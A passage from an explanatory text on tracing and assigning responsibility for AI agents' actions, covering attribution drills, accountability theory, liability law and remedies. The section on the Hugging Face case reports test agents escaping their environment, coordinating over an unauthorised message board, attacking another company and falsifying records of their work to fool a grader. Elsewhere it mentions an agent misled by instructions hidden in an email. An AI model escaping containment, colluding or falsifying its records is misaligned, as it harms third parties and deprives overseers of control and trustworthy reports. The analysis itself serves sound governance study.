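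Even a well-protected hash shows that something happened at a particular time. A competitor who saw forty entries in one night could infer that the company was preparing a large purchase.

The problem grows when records pass between companies. A supplier that receives the full chain of delegation behind an order can learn how many agents worked on it, who or what they were and how the customer organises its work. If the chain includes the team that handles acquisitions, the supplier may guess that the customer is about to buy a competitor.

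Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the chain at the border with an opaque identifier that only the sending company can look up, like the separate identifiers for each supplier described earlier. They also suggest encrypting the transaction identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it. The opaque identifier is the sensible choice for most orders.

When only the company can match an identifier to a person, the supplier depends on the company's honesty and record-keeping. If the company deletes its lookup table after six months and the supplier has a year to bring a claim, the identifier becomes useless halfway through that year. The contract should therefore set a minimum period for keeping the table. The company could also register a hash of each table entry, with a random value added, when it places the order. It then couldn't substitute a more convenient name after a dispute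 began, and the supplier would learn nothing from the hash before then.

### An attribution drill

A company can test whether its records work before it needs them:

1. Choose 200 recent agent actions at random. Take them from their effects, such as bank payments, suppliers' confirmations and changed files, because a sample from the gate's log would leave out anything that bypassed the gate.
2. Give them to someone who didn't build the system.
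3. Count an action as traced only if the records lead to one instance, one grant and one accountable owner. "PA-0417 or one of its sub-agents" is a failure.
4. Time each search, and stop after an hour.
5. Include a few test orders whose origin the organisers already know, because a search can end with the wrong name.

Suppose the investigator traces 188 of the 200. The rate is

188 / 200 = 94%

and the true rate for all the company's actions is probably between 90% and 97%. The company should report the typical search time and the slowest separately. A typical time of four minutes is little comfort if the one fraudulent payment takes two days, because by then the money may be beyond recovery.

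94% sounds good, but it matters where the 12 failures are. Suppose the results by route are these:

| Delegation route | Actions | Traced | Rate | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent orders directly | 130 | 130 | 100% | €60 |
| Sub-agents order stationery | 54 | 54 | 100% | €60 |
| Payment agent pays through a tool server | 16 | 4 | 25% | €1,900 |

If the 12 failures were spread at random across the actions, about one would be on the third route, which handles 8% of them. All 12 are on that route, so they almost certainly have a common cause. For instance, the tool server might log in to the bank with a static API key and drop the transaction identifier.

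That route also carries most of the money. The sample is worth €41,440, and the untraced payments account for 12 × €1,900 = €22,800 of it. The company can trace 94% of its agents' actions but only 45% of the money they handle. A dishonest employee who knew about the gap could also send payments through the tool server on purpose, and the failure rate in a random sample would then be a poor measure of the loss.

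The concentration makes the repair easier, because correcting one server might fix all 12 failures. If the failures had been spread over many routes, the company would have had to look for several smaller faults.

The drill can also miss a bad route altogether. If a route carries 1% of actions, a random sample of 200 has about a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of including none from that route. The next drill should therefore include at least 30 actions from every route, or all of them if there are fewer than 30, and calculate a separate rate for each route.

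## Deciding who answers for an agent's actions

The company's records may show that its invoice agent changed the desk supplier's bank details after reading an email, and that the payment agent then sent €1,900 to a fraudster. They may also list the head of accounts as the invoice agent's accountable owner. The company then knows who to ask, but somebody still has to decide whether she or anyone else did something wrong, and who bears the loss.

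### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is any person or body, such as a manager, a court or a parliament, to which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. To judge fairly, the forum also needs a standard and some evidence.

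| Requirement | For the €1,900 payment | Do good records supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| A party who must explain | The head of accounts | Yes, if the register names her |
| Someone entitled to judge | The finance director, an auditor or a court | No |
| A standard | A rule on how to check new bank details | No, though they show which rules the gate applied |
| Evidence | The email, the altered record, the gate's decision | Mostly |
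| Consequences | Repayment, a new rule, a warning | No |

If the company never wrote a rule about new bank details, the head of accounts can reply that her staff did everything the company asked. And if she alone reviews her department's losses, nobody independent will judge that reply.

Researchers don't all use the word "accountability" as Bovens does. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review that found 113 different concepts of accountability in 217 articles about non-governmental organisations. But the paper also finds broad agreement on a process with three phases: the actor gives information, the forum asks questions, and then it reaches a judgement. Logs help most with the first phase. During questioning, the finance director may ask a question whose answer isn't in any log, such as why nobody phoned the supplier.

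Cranefield and Oren list four kinds of remedy, only one of which is a punishment: putting the service right, penalising those responsible, compensating the victim and preventing a repeat. They also describe a distinction between soft accountability, where an institution only has to answer questions, and hard accountability, where someone can also impose penalties or compensation. For example, a company that publishes a frank report on its agent's mistake but pays nobody has offered only soft accountability.

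### Many hands

Several people contributed to the €1,900 loss. The head of accounts let the invoice agent edit supplier records, the finance department wrote no rule about changed accounts, and the developer sold a model that sometimes follows instructions hidden in emails. Each can truthfully say the loss would not have happened without the others.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum discusses this "problem of many hands" in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Her main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. The causes included programming errors, missing hardware safeguards and a poor response to early reports, so no single person's mistake explained the injuries.

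Nissenbaum argues that several people can each be fully answerable for their own part, and that the carelessness of others doesn't reduce anyone's share. She recommends clear standards of care for software, so that a forum can tell who fell short. She also wants to keep accountability separate from liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. An insurer can pay for a loss without anyone explaining how it happened.

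Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with many hands. It can hold the organisation answerable as a whole, the person at the top, every member for everything, or each person for their own contribution. For AI agents, it makes sense to combine the first and last. The supplier can't see inside the company, so it should be able to hold the company answerable as a whole. Inside the company, each person should answer for what they did or failed to do, because a fine paid from the company's general budget may not change anyone's behaviour.

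### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argues in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that we can fairly hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they knew enough about it and had enough control over it. Neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that learns can predict everything it will do, so for some of its actions nobody meets these conditions. He concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some harms.

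Matthias wrote about machines that keep learning while in use. The model behind the invoice agent probably doesn't learn this way, since developers usually fix a model's weights before release. But nobody can list in advance every email that would mislead it, so his point about prediction still applies.

In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), Deborah Johnson replies that no technology creates a gap in responsibility by itself. People decide whether to release a machine they don't fully understand, and others decide whether to accept "we couldn't predict it" as an excuse. A society can require somebody to agree to answer for the results before such a machine is released.

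Another reply is that responsibility requires foreseeing the kind of harm, not the exact event. The head of accounts couldn't know which email would fool the agent, but fraudsters have sent false bank details to accounts departments for years, so she could have expected an attempt. This reply is convincing for the €1,900 but weaker for a kind of harm that nobody has described before. The law can still make someone pay for such a harm, but Matthias's argument is about blame, and having to pay doesn't show that a person deserves blame.

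### Dividing the duties before deployment

After a loss, everyone has a reason to describe their own role as small. The company should therefore agree on duties before the agent starts work:

1. List the harmful things the agent could do, such as paying the wrong account, and the failures that could lead to each.
2. For each failure, choose the party best placed to prevent it. That party needs both the information to notice the failure and the power to stop it.
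3. Write the duty so that an outsider can tell whether the party met it. "Withdraw a leaked credential within five minutes of a report" passes this test, but "keep credentials secure" does not.
4. State what evidence the party must keep and who may demand it.
5. Name the person or body that will judge a dispute, and the consequences of a breach.
6. Put outside parties' duties into contracts, because the company's own table doesn't bind its suppliers.
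7. Look for failures that no party can prevent. The company should then remove that power from the agent or set money aside for the loss.

For the company's purchasing and payment agents, the result might look like this:

| Party | Main duty | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Disclose known weaknesses and give notice before changing the model | Test results and notices |
| Deployer (the company) | Choose the agents' tools and limits, name their owners, and answer to outsiders | Register entries and approvals |
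| User (Alice) | Ask only for what the company needs and report odd results | Her requests |
| Tool provider | Carry out each request as sent and report the true result | Signed receipts |
| Credential issuer | Give credentials to the right agents and withdraw them on time | Records of issue and withdrawal |
| Gate operator | Apply the current policy to every action | Decision log |

Cranefield and Oren describe a useful rule that Baldoni and colleagues wrote for software agents. An agent is accountable only for goals it has explicitly accepted, and it can state what resources it needs before accepting one. If it asks for too little and accepts an impossible goal, it is still accountable. The rule works at least as well for people. If the gate operator needs a live feed of changed bank accounts to do its job, it should ask for one before signing.

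A small company usually can't negotiate with a large model developer, whose standard terms may exclude most duties, so it should assume it is responsible for any duty that nobody else has accepted. The problem grows when agents from several companies work together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* identifies who is in a position to act on each risk it examines, and finds that some fall to no existing party.

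### Three versions of the €1,900 loss

The company usually still owes the real supplier for the desks, so it may pay €3,800 for €1,900 worth of furniture unless it recovers the money. Who should bear the loss depends on how the fraudster's account got onto the supplier's record.

Suppose first that no rule required a person to confirm changes to bank details. The invoice agent was allowed to make them, and the gate applied its policy correctly. The finance department has to explain why the rule was missing, and the company bears the loss. The gate operator shares the blame only if it had promised to hold payments to new accounts. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account, so the company might also have a claim against the bank. But that claim is weak if the bank reported a mismatch and the company's software ignored the warning.

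In another version, a thief used the invoice agent's leaked credential to change the record. Suppose the company reported the leak at 10:00 and the credential issuer had promised to act within five minutes. If the thief changed the record at 10:20, the issuer broke its promise and should pay. If the change came at 10:03, the issuer still had two minutes to act, and whoever leaked the credential is responsible. The claim may depend on when the leak was reported and when the record was changed, so the company and the issuer should each keep a copy of both timestamps.

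Finally, the gate software may be defective. The company did require a statement from the bank, and the bank replied that the name didn't match, but a programming error made the gate treat the reply as a match. The company's claim is against the software's vendor, but many software contracts limit what a vendor must pay, often to a year's fees. If the gate costs €100 a month, the company could recover €1,200 and would bear the other €700 itself, even though it did nothing wrong.

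### The law in December 2026

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is an early ruling against a company that deployed an AI system. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy, on another page of its website, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

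British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The chatbot also only gave information, whereas an agent would have sold the ticket. But a company will probably find it even harder to avoid responsibility for its software's actions than for the information it gives customers.

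The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that 49 US states have adopted, covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew of it or read the terms. Alice's company therefore couldn't escape an order for twelve chairs just because no employee had seen it. The section doesn't cover who pays when an agent causes harm, or whether an agent exceeded its authority.

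The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

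The law doesn't make AI companies pay for every harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill noted that Californians already had a general duty of ordinary care, and a plaintiff who relies on that duty still has to prove a breach. Part of Matthias's problem also remains, because a defendant who can't argue that the agent acted on its own can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Courts will have to decide how to distinguish the two arguments.

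The European Union has revised its Product Liability Directive to cover software, including AI. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write them into national law. The manufacturer of a defective product is liable even if it took care. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

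The Directive would not help Alice's company, however. It protects individuals against injury, damage to property and the loss of data they don't use for work, but it doesn't cover a business that loses money through a fraudulent payment. The company would have to rely on its contract or on national negligence law.

A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made negligence claims easier. A claimant could have asked a court to order disclosure of evidence about a high-risk AI system, and in some cases the court would have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the system's output. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims about the careless use of AI therefore still depend mainly on national law.

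Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary guidance and creates no new right to sue. It recommends limiting an agent's powers in advance, making people meaningfully accountable and dividing responsibilities among developers, deployers and suppliers. A court could still use it as evidence of what a careful company would do, a standard that many disputes about agents lack.

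### The Hugging Face case

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models when its agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published the most detailed outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

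These agents are an extreme case of the problem of many hands. One agent coordinated much of the earlier work, and METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. But singling out that agent would achieve little, since another copy of the same model could probably have taken its place.

OpenAI's staff had the same problem. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realise that the board existed or what it meant. The company had much of the information it needed, but that information hadn't reached the people with the power to act on it.

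OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that the agents had taken dangerous actions "that no human directed". That is close to Matthias's argument, but OpenAI did not use it to deny responsibility. It also acknowledged that it ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also says OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The suit names two OpenAI organisations and up to 100 unidentified defendants, a common way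 to let a plaintiff add people or companies later.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta rejected "the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, Wall Street Journal). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that California's lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

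OpenAI's reply may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it is a weak answer to the claim of foreseeability, because a problem that every laboratory knows about is easier to foresee. The reply could help more in a dispute over reasonable care, because common practice is evidence of what is reasonable. But a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court found tugboats unfit for their voyage because they lacked working radios, which would have let the crews hear the storm warnings, although few tug owners supplied radios at the time.

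No court has yet ruled on California's claims. So far, the power to obtain an explanation and the power to impose consequences have belonged to different organizations. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, but METR can't fine anyone. California's Attorney General can ask a court for penalties, but says OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents. Fifteen states have also demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

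METR's evidence has limits as well. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that the report discloses any removal important to its conclusions. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and these agents were often unreliable. Unlike a court, METR depends on companies' invitations, and it acknowledges that some of its drafting decisions took account of the risk that companies would stop inviting outside investigators.

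METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A law could make that access a condition of testing dangerous models, so that investigators wouldn't have to rely on a company's goodwill.

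### Strict liability, insurance, deposits and suspension

| Remedy | Does the victim get paid? | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Yes, if the defendant has the money | The victim need not prove carelessness | Careful companies pay too |
| Insurance | Usually, up to a limit | Covers losses the company can't afford | One fault can hit many customers at once |
| Deposit | Yes, up to the amount deposited | The money is there before any harm | Ties up cash |
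| Suspension | No | Stops further harm | Stops useful work |

Under strict liability, a company pays for harm it causes even if it wasn't careless. Nissenbaum favoured this for some software, partly because outsiders can rarely find out how careful a developer was. Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) gives an economic argument for it. A company that is liable only for carelessness pays nothing once it takes reasonable care, however often it does something risky. Under strict liability it pays for the harm anyway, so it also has a reason to run fewer agents or give them less power. But victims may then take less care. If the gate's vendor always paid for misdirected payments, the company using the gate would have less reason to phone its suppliers. A fair rule would therefore reduce the payment when the victim was careless.

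Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 2% chance a year of losing €1,900 in this way. The expected loss is €38 per company, so an insurer could charge €50 and collect €50,000 a year. But many companies use the same few models. If a newly discovered trick worked on 400 of the companies in one week, the insurer would owe €760,000, or about 15 years of premiums. Insurers can limit this by capping what they pay for any one fault, but then customers lose full cover when a fault affects many of them at once.

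Deposits pay out quickly. Ramil and colleagues propose committing collateral to an agent's actions in advance, so that the money is available even if the owner later disappears. A €10,000 deposit from the gate's vendor would cover five losses of €1,900, with €500 left towards a sixth. Someone would still have to decide whether each claim was genuine, and requiring a deposit large enough to cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face would exclude almost every developer.

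Suspension is the most immediate remedy. It doesn't compensate anyone, but the invoice agent can't alter another supplier's record while suspended. The company should suspend only that agent if its settings were wrong, and every agent that uses the model if the model caused the error. After the July attack, OpenAI isolated the model mainly responsible and delayed some of its training runs. Suspending the operator is more drastic because it would stop all 40 of the company's agents, including those that had worked properly. It is justified when the operator hides evidence or keeps starting new agents with the same fault.

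These remedies work well in sequence. The company suspends the agent within minutes, an insurer or a deposit covers the loss within weeks, and a court or arbitrator later decides who should bear the final cost.

### Agents that give accounts

Most research on accountability treats an AI agent as something that people must explain. Cranefield and Oren want agents themselves to give accounts of their actions, demand accounts from other agents and change their behaviour as a result. They see accountability mainly as a way to learn and improve future conduct, with punishment as only one part of it.

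Their fictional example is a team of robots and drones working after an earthquake. A robot delivers supplies several hours late, and the human operator asks why. It replies that it took a detour to let a rescue robot through and then met an obstacle missing from its map. The operator asks why it didn't request a new map. The robot explains that a rule allowed such requests only when the map was at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator changes the limit to one hour and tells the drones to postpone maintenance so they can map more often.

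A few days later, several drones fail because of the postponed maintenance. The operator's supervisor finds that the operator never consulted a technician and makes doing so compulsory. The robots' answers had helped to find a bad rule, but a person made the next mistake and had to answer for it.

The same process might have saved the €1,900. Before paying, the payment agent could have asked the invoice agent why the supplier's account had changed. The answer, "because of an email", would have been a good reason to stop and ask a person. Agents can ask this question before every payment, which no finance manager has time to do.

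One argument for holding only people and organisations answerable is that an agent has no money or career to lose. If the company penalises the invoice agent, future payments will change only if somebody changes the agent's instructions, tools or model. Naming the agent as the responsible party would also give companies the excuse that Air Canada tried to use. Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that people would blame the computer to avoid blame themselves.

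The accounts themselves may also be unreliable. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals for which it may be held to account. The agents in the July attack instead researched ways to alter the records of their work, because they wrongly believed that an automated grader would read those records to see whether they had cheated. METR found at least some small-scale falsification in about 7% of the records it evaluated.

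Agents can therefore help with the first two phases, giving information and answering questions, as long as someone checks their answers against records the agents can't change. Judgement and consequences should remain with people and organisations. When the payment agent reports that the account changed because of an email, the finance director can use that as evidence, but the head of accounts still has to explain why an email was enough to change it.
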